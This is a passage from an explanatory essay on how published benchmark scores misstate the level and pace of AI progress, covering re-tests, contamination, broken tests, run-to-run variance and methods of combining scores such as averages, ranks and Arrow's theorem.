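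Unreleased models are missing from nearly every source. Arena's leaderboard, for example, lists only generally available models, under a policy published in September 2025, when it was called LMArena. If companies always waited three months before releasing a model, public records would run three months late but show the right pace of progress. If the wait grew over time, progress would look slower than it was, and if the wait shrank, progress would look faster.

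Whether a survey overstates or understates progress depends on what is missing from the literature, whether that gap is growing, and whether the survey uses the best score or an average.

| What is missing | Effect on the apparent level of AI | Effect on the apparent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Records that nobody entered in the database | Too low | None if coverage is constant; too fast if it rises, too slow if it falls |
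| Records published outside papers | Too low in a survey of papers | Too slow while their share grows |
| The newest models, in applied studies | Too low in an average; little effect on a SOTA curve | Too slow in an average while the gap widens |
| Developers' unfavourable scores | Too high | Too fast while selection becomes more common |
| Researchers' failed attempts | Too high in an average; none on a SOTA curve | None on a SOTA curve, but flat stretches can look like lack of interest |
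| Unreleased models | Too low | None if the delay before release is constant; too slow if it grows |

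## Re-testing published scores

A higher published score can mean a better system, but it can also come from easier questions, more attempts or training data that contained the answers. Researchers can check this directly by running the systems again under controlled conditions. Several groups have done this, first with image classifiers and recommendation algorithms and later with language models.

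For measuring the pace of progress, the important question is whether a fault affects old and new systems equally. If each published score is the system's true performance plus an error $e$, then

$$\text{published gain} = \text{true gain} + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an old system has a published score of 60% and a new one 70%. If both scores are 5 points too high, the 10-point gain is still right. But if the old score is 2 points too high and the new one 8 points too high, the true gain is 4 points, from 58% to 62%.

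### New images for old benchmarks

For almost a decade, researchers tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures, and often also used those pictures to tune their systems. Classifiers could therefore have improved on the test images without getting better at recognising others. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, asked crowd workers which ones showed the relevant object, and sampled 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 new images from the original source. They then ran published models from a decade of research on both sets.

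Every model had a lower score on the new images.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cudaconvnet, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: a 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

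These ImageNet scores are based on one guess per image. With five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, although the top model on the original images came third on the new ones. The published ranking was therefore a good guide to which of two models was better, unless their scores were very close.

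The drops are too large to be due to chance, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. If years of tuning on the old images had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They also made two other ImageNet sets from images that the crowd workers had picked more often. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third, although all three contained only correctly labelled images.

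The choice of images therefore affects scores a great deal, but it does not fully explain the drop. Workers picked the images in the main new set slightly more often than the original ones (73% of the time against 71%), so by that measure the new set should have been a little easier. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning could have inflated all the old scores by about the same amount, which their comparison would not detect.

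An error of that kind would not change the measured pace of progress. According to Recht and colleagues, each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.7. Measured in points, the old tests would have understated progress, but they would have overstated it if progress means the share of errors that newer models removed. The table compares the early model on each benchmark with the best one.

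| Gain from the early model to the best | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, in points | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, share of errors removed | 86% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, on the skill scale | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, in points | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet, share of errors removed | 61% | 50% |
| ImageNet, on the skill scale | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The skill scale comes from a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration. Each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and

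$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(s_j - \tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, to an accuracy puts it on a scale where a harder test with the same spread of difficulty lowers every classifier by the same distance. On this scale, the gains on the old and new tests are almost equal. The published scores were therefore too high as a measure of how well classifiers recognise new images, but they gave a reasonable picture of how fast classifiers were improving.

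### Old methods with proper tuning

A paper normally compares its new method with older ones, called baselines. If the researchers tune the new method carefully and the baselines badly, the gain will look larger than it is. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for this problem in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep-learning method for producing a short list of recommendations. They could reproduce the results of only seven, because the others lacked working code or usable data.

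They then ran simple methods on the same data, such as recommending items that similar users liked, and tried 35 settings for each. Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh clearly beat them, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. On the Epinions dataset, a neural method from 2018 put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Recommending the same popular items to everybody succeeded 54% of the time, but the paper that introduced the neural method had not tried this. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods often beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

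*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Many papers claimed more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues re-tested 14 variants from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and image processing. They chose the settings without using the test set and averaged ten runs. The scores below are the percentage of searches in which the first result was right.

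| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products sold online | 73.1 | 76.2 |

Part of the claimed progress came from baseline scores that were far too low. Some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Later researchers copied the low scores instead of re-running the method. A SOTA curve that starts from such a score is too steep because the error lowers only its early part.

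Part of the gain a paper reports can come from using a better network rather than from its new training method. Musgrave and colleagues say that a widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 but compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found the right bird in 48.7% of searches and GoogleNet in 41.1%. The complete system was better, so its score belongs on a curve of what systems could do, but it was a mistake to credit the whole gain to the new training method. A collection of scores can therefore show accurately how fast systems improved and still mislead readers about which ideas caused the improvement.

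Most of the metric-learning papers also tuned their methods on the test set. Recht and colleagues found no sign that this had distorted the trend in image classification, but they did not test metric learning, where the datasets are much smaller than ImageNet.

### Training for the test

Developers can prepare a language model for a type of test without showing it any of the test's questions, for example by including thousands of other multiple-choice questions in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this practice legitimate and perhaps unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

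They tested 56 base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have not gone through the later training that turns them into assistants. They divided them into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the computing power used in training, $c_e$ the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, $r$ the score for guessing and $\varepsilon$ random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the lead of the newer models after allowing for computing power.

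Next, they gave every model the same extra training on the task and measured the lead again. This training used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models | Lead after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

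To test their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model that had been trained with enough computing power and gave the copies only the extra training. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead over the older ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also showed that memorised questions were probably not the main cause of the newer models' lead. On other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard procedure takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same answers were listed as lettered options. A model that had memorised the questions should have had some advantage in both formats. Conversely, the lead on MMLU almost disappeared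 without the lettered options. The newer models were better at answering lettered multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

This fault favours newer systems, so it distorts the measured pace of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that giving all models the same preparation for the test reduces the measured progress since November 2023 to about a sixth. But they measure accuracy for a given amount of training computing power, which leaves out the gains developers made by using more of it. Their measure also doesn't count reductions in the computing power needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many and needed similar computing power to train. The adjustment is also less suitable for someone who wants to use a model as delivered, because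 that person benefits from the preparation it has already had.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. They first trained each model on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In published results for one family of models with 7 billion parameters, versions trained for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly disappeared after the extra training.

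Practising on the test questions does not seem to invalidate the comparison, because when Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions, their scores on the other half were almost the same. A stronger objection is that the practice is itself training in reasoning. The experiment shows that much of the published gain was easy to get, but it does not show that the gain was never real. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a much stronger model, also kept its lead.

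Unfamiliar tests can make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models did badly at first on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, but that after the same kind of practice a model was about as accurate as human doctors.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), it can also happen through datasets derived from a benchmark, even if they contain no exact copy of a question. Researchers may add to the problem by typing test questions into a chatbot whose operator can keep them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had been exposed this way in roughly a year.

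People who have the training data can search it for copied test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. The comparison combined three methods that catch different kinds of copying.

- Exact-span matching looks for identical stretches of text and finds a verbatim copy.
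- Near-duplicate retrieval ranks texts by similarity and can find a copy in which somebody changed the time and the speed.
- Semantic comparison looks at meaning and can find the same problem rewritten about a ship.

*BAITBENCH* points out that string matching alone misses paraphrases. Even the combined check compared only the questions, not the reference answers, so it would not detect a solution that had leaked without its question.

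Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, so they have to judge from its behaviour whether it has seen a benchmark's answers. One sign is that the model reproduces an answer in a form it is very unlikely to have reached on its own. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI found models from three companies, including its own, reproducing the exact fixes for some SWE-bench tasks.

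Another sign is a drop on newer questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the mathematics test AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, as in the ImageNet re-test, but probably not all of it, because models trained on worked solutions kept their gains better across tests. The cause could also be contamination or repeated tuning on the 2024 questions, but we can't tell which from the scores.

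These methods can show that contamination is likely, but they do not produce a corrected score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that existing methods are at best a partial success.

Contamination tends to make progress look too fast, because later models have more and more opportunities to train on a benchmark's test questions, while a model trained before the benchmark appeared cannot have trained on the finished test. This difference is smaller when the test uses older public material. SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2024, but its tasks come from the public history of software projects, so even earlier models could have trained on some of the original fixes.

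### Broken tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. According to Whale Alert, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model had repeatedly failed and found faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the task did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

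The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because it expected to find faults in them. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass them and the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The true figure is uncertain because auditing failed tasks does not reveal tests that wrongly accept bad solutions.

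A faulty test of this kind normally lowers every system's score equally, but contamination can make the effect uneven. A model that has seen the original fix may know the required function name and pass the test, while one that solves the problem independently fails. A higher score near the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified could therefore be evidence that a model remembers more of the original fixes.

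OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Whale Alert reports that models with about 70% on the old benchmark scored about 23% on the public part of the new one. The new tasks are also longer and closer to real work, so that drop does not measure contamination. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited this benchmark too, using a pipeline that flagged likely faults by reviewing models' attempts and the records of their failures. The 57-point rise may be mostly real, but the scores alone cannot show how much of it is.

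Epoch AI's 2026 correction of FrontierMath illustrates a different problem. If a share $b$ of the problems is broken and every answer to them counts as wrong, then

$$\text{published score} = (1 - b) \times \text{score on the sound problems}$$

With $b = 0.4$, as in the hardest tier, a system that solves 60% of the sound problems scores 36%. Every gain shrinks in the same proportion, so the scores still show when progress sped up or slowed down, until they get close to the ceiling of 60%. Correcting the test could distort the record more. The same system would score 60% on the corrected version, so a record that joined the two versions would show a 24-point jump without any change in the system. Epoch AI's rescaling of the old scores is meant to prevent this. These figures are a worst case, since a right answer to a flawed problem is not always marked wrong.

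### Seeds, settings and software

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the scores varied by up to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation, but for 30 independent questions that cannot exceed about 9 points:

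$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

The 15-point figure is probably the difference between a model's best and worst runs. That is still a large difference, equal to more than four questions at 3.3 points each.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computers moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. Developers had used different settings. Some reported a single run on AIME and others the average of 64 runs, and the maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (pieces of words).

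When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested small reasoning models under standard conditions, the scores on AIME 2024 were well below the published ones. The gains reported for recent methods over a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were within that model's own random variation. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the random part of the error by a factor of about three ($\sqrt{10}$), but it does not make the test's 30 questions a better sample of mathematics.

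If researchers make more attempts over time and publish their best score instead of an average, random variation raises the published scores of newer systems more than those of older ones.

The software around a model can matter even more than these settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments in which a system has to work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view, a 37-point difference due entirely to the test setup.

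The 62.7% can be compared with the scores of other models tested in the same way, and the 99.9% shows what this model can do with software that suits it. The 99.9% should not be plotted on a curve with earlier models' scores from the standard software. The standard software may still understate newer models' progress, because they may depend more on software designed for them.

Collections of scores often mix test setups. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the results Epoch AI takes from outside sources generally do not use the same software for every model. Papers often leave out the details needed to correct for this. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, among papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

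### What the metric rewards

A score can be accurate and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Metric-learning papers often used normalised mutual information, which compares the groups that a system forms with the true categories. When Musgrave and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, GoogleNet scored 23.6 out of 100 on the bird dataset and 81.2 on the product dataset. The metric gives high values when there are many categories, and the product dataset has about 20,000. Someone who did not know that an untrained network could score 81.2 might take that for an excellent result.

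Another popular metric counts only whether the first search result is right, so improvements in later results don't change the score. Suppose ten images in a collection match a search. A system that puts one of them first gets 100% whether it finds only that one or all ten. Musgrave and colleagues preferred a metric that gives 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

The MMLU re-test raised a similar question about validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, but part of the score depends on skill at multiple choice. Similarly, SWE-bench counts a code change as a success if it passes the tests, but the people who maintain the software may reject a passing change because it is hard to read or causes problems elsewhere. Such doubts apply to many other benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Bean and colleagues (2025)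 of 445 language-model benchmarks, which makes eight recommendations for designing more valid ones.

A poor metric distorts the measured pace of progress when developers learn to raise scores without improving the systems' work, because newer systems' scores are then inflated more than older ones'. A metric that is equally poor for every system does not necessarily distort the pace.

### When equal faults become unequal

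Most of these faults can leave a trend usable or distort it, depending on how the scores came about.

| Fault | Leaves the trend usable when | Distorts it when |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually easy or hard questions | Every system takes the same version | A new version replaces the old one partway through the record |
| Badly tuned baselines | Somebody reruns the old methods properly | Early scores come from weak copies of old methods |
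| Training for the task | Every system gets equal preparation | Only the newer systems had it |
| Contamination | All systems had the same access to the questions | The record includes models from before and after the leak |
| Broken tests | Scores are well below the ceiling | Scores are near the ceiling, or newer models know the fixes |
| Random variation | Everyone reports an average of many runs | The number of attempts behind each record grows |
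| Test setup | One group tests every system in the same way | The software improves along with the models |

Most of the distortions make progress look too fast. The main exceptions are broken tests that cap scores, a standard setup that does not suit newer models, and a change to harder questions. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different benchmarks at different times.

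The most useful re-test for measuring pace includes at least one old and one new system, and compares the gap between their scores with the published gap. It needs enough questions to measure that gap precisely. If two systems each solve about half of a test and their successes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points with 30 questions and 3 points with 500. The old system must also still be available. Recht and colleagues could download or retrain classifiers from a decade of research, but if a company withdraws a language model that runs only on its own computers, nobody else can repeat the test.

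## Combining scores by averages, ranks and counts

Even faultless published scores would not by themselves show how fast AI is advancing overall, because they come in different units, such as percentages, error rates and chess ratings, and some tests are much harder than others. Any overall figure therefore depends on the method used to combine the scores.

### Two systems and two tests

System A scores 90% on a reading test and 20% on a mathematics test, while System B scores 80% and 28%. Which system is ahead depends on how the scores are combined.

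| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55 | 54 | A |
| Average, with mathematics rescaled to the best score so far (40%) | 70 | 75 | B |
| Geometric mean | 42.4 | 47.3 | B |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| Tests solved, at 85% or more | 1 | 0 | A |
| Tests solved, at 25% or more | 1 | 2 | B |

A plain average gives a point the same weight on every test, so model A's 10-point lead in reading outweighs model B's 8-point lead in mathematics. This equal weighting is hard to defend if a point in mathematics takes much more work to gain.

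Rescaling tries to correct for this by measuring how far each system has come from the floor to the ceiling:

$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In the table, both floors are zero and the ceiling in mathematics is 40%, so A's 20% becomes 50 and B's 28% becomes 70. The method assumes that covering the same share of the distance from floor to ceiling is equally valuable on every test, and it needs the right floor and ceiling. If the reading test has two choices per question, guessing scores 50% on average. With that as the floor, the reading scores become 80 and 60, and both systems average 65.

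The best score so far is a poor ceiling because it changes. The relative improvements that Ott and colleagues calculated have the same weakness. If a third system scores 90% in mathematics, A's average falls to 56.1 and B's to 55.6, which puts A ahead again although nobody has retested either system.

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It puts B ahead because B's mathematics score is 40% higher than A's, while A's reading score is only 12.5% higher than B's. Multiplying all the scores on a test by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so this method needs no ceiling. But a single score of zero makes the mean zero, and the ranking can depend on whether the scores count successes or failures. The geometric mean of the error rates is 28.3% for A and 37.9% for B, which puts A ahead.

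Average rank uses only the order of the systems on each test. It can combine seconds with percentages, but a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 30 points. A count of solved tests depends only on whether each score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, a system that scores 84% on every test gets the same total as one that scores 5%. A count also gives every entry the same weight, so 46 Atari games dominate the solved metrics in the EFF notebook.

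### Comparing gains

Measuring progress means comparing gains, and the comparison depends just as much on the choice of unit. Suppose the best accuracy in speech recognition rises from 90% to 95% in a year, and the best accuracy in question answering rises from 50% to 55%.

| Unit | Speech recognition | Question answering | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| Relative accuracy | 5.6% | 10% | Question answering |
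| Share of errors removed | 50% | 10% | Speech recognition |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.20 | Speech recognition |

The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. Swapping successes and failures changes only the sign of the log-odds, whereas relative accuracy and relative errors give opposite answers in this example. Many statistical scales use log-odds partly for this reason.

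But log-odds are very sensitive to a test's ceiling when scores are close to it. If faulty labels limit scores on both tests to 96%, dividing each score by that ceiling raises the gain in speech recognition from 0.75 to 1.85, but the gain in question answering only from 0.20 to 0.21.

We therefore can't say which task advanced faster without choosing a unit, and the best choice depends on the use. If each right answer saves a clerk a minute, going from 50% to 55% accuracy is as valuable as going from 90% to 95%. If a job needs 20 right answers in a row and mistakes are independent, a system with 90% accuracy finishes it 12% of the time and one with 95% finishes it 36% of the time, while a system with 50% or 55% would almost never finish it.

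### Arrow's theorem

Ranks appear to avoid the problem of units, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that they have a limit of their own. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule for turning the rankings on several tests into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

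- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent order, so if K is above L and L is above M, K is above M.
- If K is above L on every test, K is above L overall.
- No single test decides the overall order regardless of the others.
- The overall order of K and L depends only on their order on each test, and adding or removing another model doesn't change it.

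Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called K, L and M. A fourth model, N, then joins.

| Number of tests | Order before | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | K, L, M | K, L, N, M |
| 3 | L, M, K | L, N, M, K |
| 2 | M, K, L | M, K, L, N |

One common rule counts how often each model beats another. Before N is added, K and L have 10 wins each and M has 7. Afterwards, L has 19, K has 16 and M has 9. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for K, but their rankings give 16. The order is the same either way.) Adding N moves L ahead of K, even though K and L keep the same order on every test and N is worse than L on all nine. Counting wins therefore fails the last condition. So does average rank, which gives the same order when every model has taken every test.

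Majority voting compares each pair of models separately, so adding another model cannot change the result for that pair. In the same example, K beats L on six tests out of nine, L beats M on seven, and M beats K on five. These results form a circle, so majority voting does not produce a consistent order. Ranking by a single test avoids both problems but ignores all the other tests.

The remaining option is to stop requiring a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) checked how often real rankings cause problems. They used results from HELM, an evaluation framework that had tested 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and treated metrics such as accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. When they searched for problems, they found circles in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model changed the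 order of others under average rank. When they added Llama 2 to the table for a world history test, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already there.

These searches show that problems are possible almost everywhere, but they were much less common in ordinary comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, and majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The order was practically always consistent when the metrics were three versions of accuracy, and was consistent 80.84% of the time when they were accuracy, speed and length.

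They also identify conditions that guarantee a consistent order when the number of metrics is odd. One is that the models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each metric has a single best point on the line and models get worse in both directions from it. When no such condition holds, they advise checking directly whether the majority results give a consistent order and reporting it if they do. If they don't, one can still name a model that beats all the others or, failing that, a shortlist. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML repository, 40 gave a consistent order, 21 more had a clear winner and 18 others allowed a shortlist.

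### Using the size of the scores

Averages of scores fall outside Arrow's theorem because they use more information than ranks. According to Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1979 that adding up people's utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out the plain average either, since adding another model cannot change A's 55 or B's 54. Arrow first dismissed information beyond ranks as meaningless, but *Arrow's impossibility theorem* on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that he later called this a mistake.

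The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar argument by Amartya Sen, that judging social outcomes may require comparable measurements of welfare as well as rankings. Measuring AI progress is more like judging social outcomes than running an election, so it is reasonable in principle to use the size of the scores as well as their order.

Averaging avoids the problem only if a point on one test is comparable with a point on another. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that it may not be, because tests can differ in scale or difficulty. Suppose someone replaces half of the answer key of the two-choice reading test with coin flips. A's reading score falls to 70% and B's to 65%. A still leads in reading, but B now has the higher plain average, 46.5 to A's 45. The noise has halved A's lead in reading, which affects the order in the same way as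 halving the weight of the reading test. Rescaling to the best score so far doesn't avoid the problem at all, because a new record in mathematics can then reverse the order of A and B.

### Breadth and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily this kind of noise changes the order of models on seven benchmarks that average scores. They used an algorithm to search for the noise that would change the overall order most. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tests put the models in the same order and 1 if the orders are unrelated. Three of the benchmarks show the range of results.

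| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (its predecessor) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (reasoning, mathematics and science) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96, though the exact figure means little with so few benchmarks. The two are linked because changing the weights can change the order only when the tests disagree about it.

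These are worst cases, in which the algorithm could randomise about 99% of the answers on a test. A milder experiment is more relevant to everyday use. At least half of the answers on every test stayed intact, which is like letting the weights differ by a factor of two, and two careful people could easily choose weights that differ by that much. Even then, 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, and one model could move by 45% of the places in the table.

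The link was weaker on 11 benchmarks that count wins, with a correlation of 0.61. Here the algorithm added weaker models to the top fifth of each table. On more than half of the benchmarks, this could move a model by at least half the length of that top fifth. On seven of the 11, half the length was only two places, because they had 26 models each and so about five in the top fifth.

The measured pace of AI progress depends more on the choice of weights in a broad index than in a narrow one. If general knowledge scores rise by 2 points a year and programming scores by 20, an index that weights them equally rises by 11 points a year. An index that gives programming three quarters of the weight rises by 15.5.

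### Missing scores

These methods assume that every system has taken every test, which is rarely true of published results. In the invented example below, P does better than every other system on the tests they share, and R does worse than every other system on the tests they share.

| System | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average of reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 70 | 30 | 64 |
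| Q | 88 | 64 | – | 76 |
| R | 85 | – | – | 85 |

Averaging only the reported scores reverses the true order and gives developers a reason to skip hard tests. Counting a missing score as zero puts P first, but it penalizes systems that nobody has tested, including most old ones. Keeping only the tests that every system took leaves one test, and keeping only the systems with complete results leaves only P.

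Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, warn that dropping tests or results can bias the comparison, and propose a method based on ranks. For each test, the method considers every complete order that agrees with the known results. On the medium test, P is above Q and R could be first, second or third. R is above P in one of these three orders and above Q in two, so it gets a third of a win against P and two thirds against Q. When neither system in a pair has a score, each gets half a win. The method then adds up each system's wins, as in the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century. Here P gets 4.67 wins, Q 2.33 and R 2, which is the right order.

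Himmi and colleagues report that their method is more robust than existing ones, based on a collection of over 131 million scores. But it assumes that a system with a missing result was equally likely to finish in any position, which is wrong when developers hide bad results. Missing results can also distort the ranking when nobody is hiding anything. If P and Q take another medium test and P wins again, Q gains a third of a win and R, which didn't take the test, gains a whole one. R then passes Q, although Q beat it on the only test they both took. The method also produces only a ranking, so it cannot show how fast scores are rising.

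The most direct remedy for missing scores is to run the tests, if the systems are still available and somebody can pay for it. Another is to estimate each test's difficulty and each system's ability together, as statistical capability scales do.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes a widely used weighted average called the Intelligence Index. The company runs every component benchmark itself, which avoids most gaps in the scores but costs money. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task in June 2026.

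Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026) describes a total score that combines nine tests in four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up 25% of the total. Individual tests count for between 5% and 15%, so a point on some tests adds three times as much to the total as a point on others.

Most components are percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating. The company converts it with a fixed floor and ceiling:

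$$\text{component score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings from 500 to 2,500 into component scores from 0 to 100. Ratings below that range score 0, and ratings above it score 100. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, which converts to 25. Within the range, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the component and 0.75 to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, which is a good way to keep later models from changing it. But the range is the company's own choice, and a narrower range would make each Elo point count for more.

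The weights are also a choice. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reweights many of the same tests for six fields of work, based on how often each skill comes up in that field. AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business applications, counts for 5% of the legal index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. Both indexes can be right for their users and still show different amounts of progress from the same results.

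Scores from different versions of an index do not form a continuous series. Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, after leading models had mastered some of the old tests. It replaced three tests with three others, and VentureBeat reports that it did so to restore room for improvement. The table combines version 3.0 scores from AIgazine, version 4.0 scores from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and version 4.1 scores from Artificial Analysis.

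| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73 | 48 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | |
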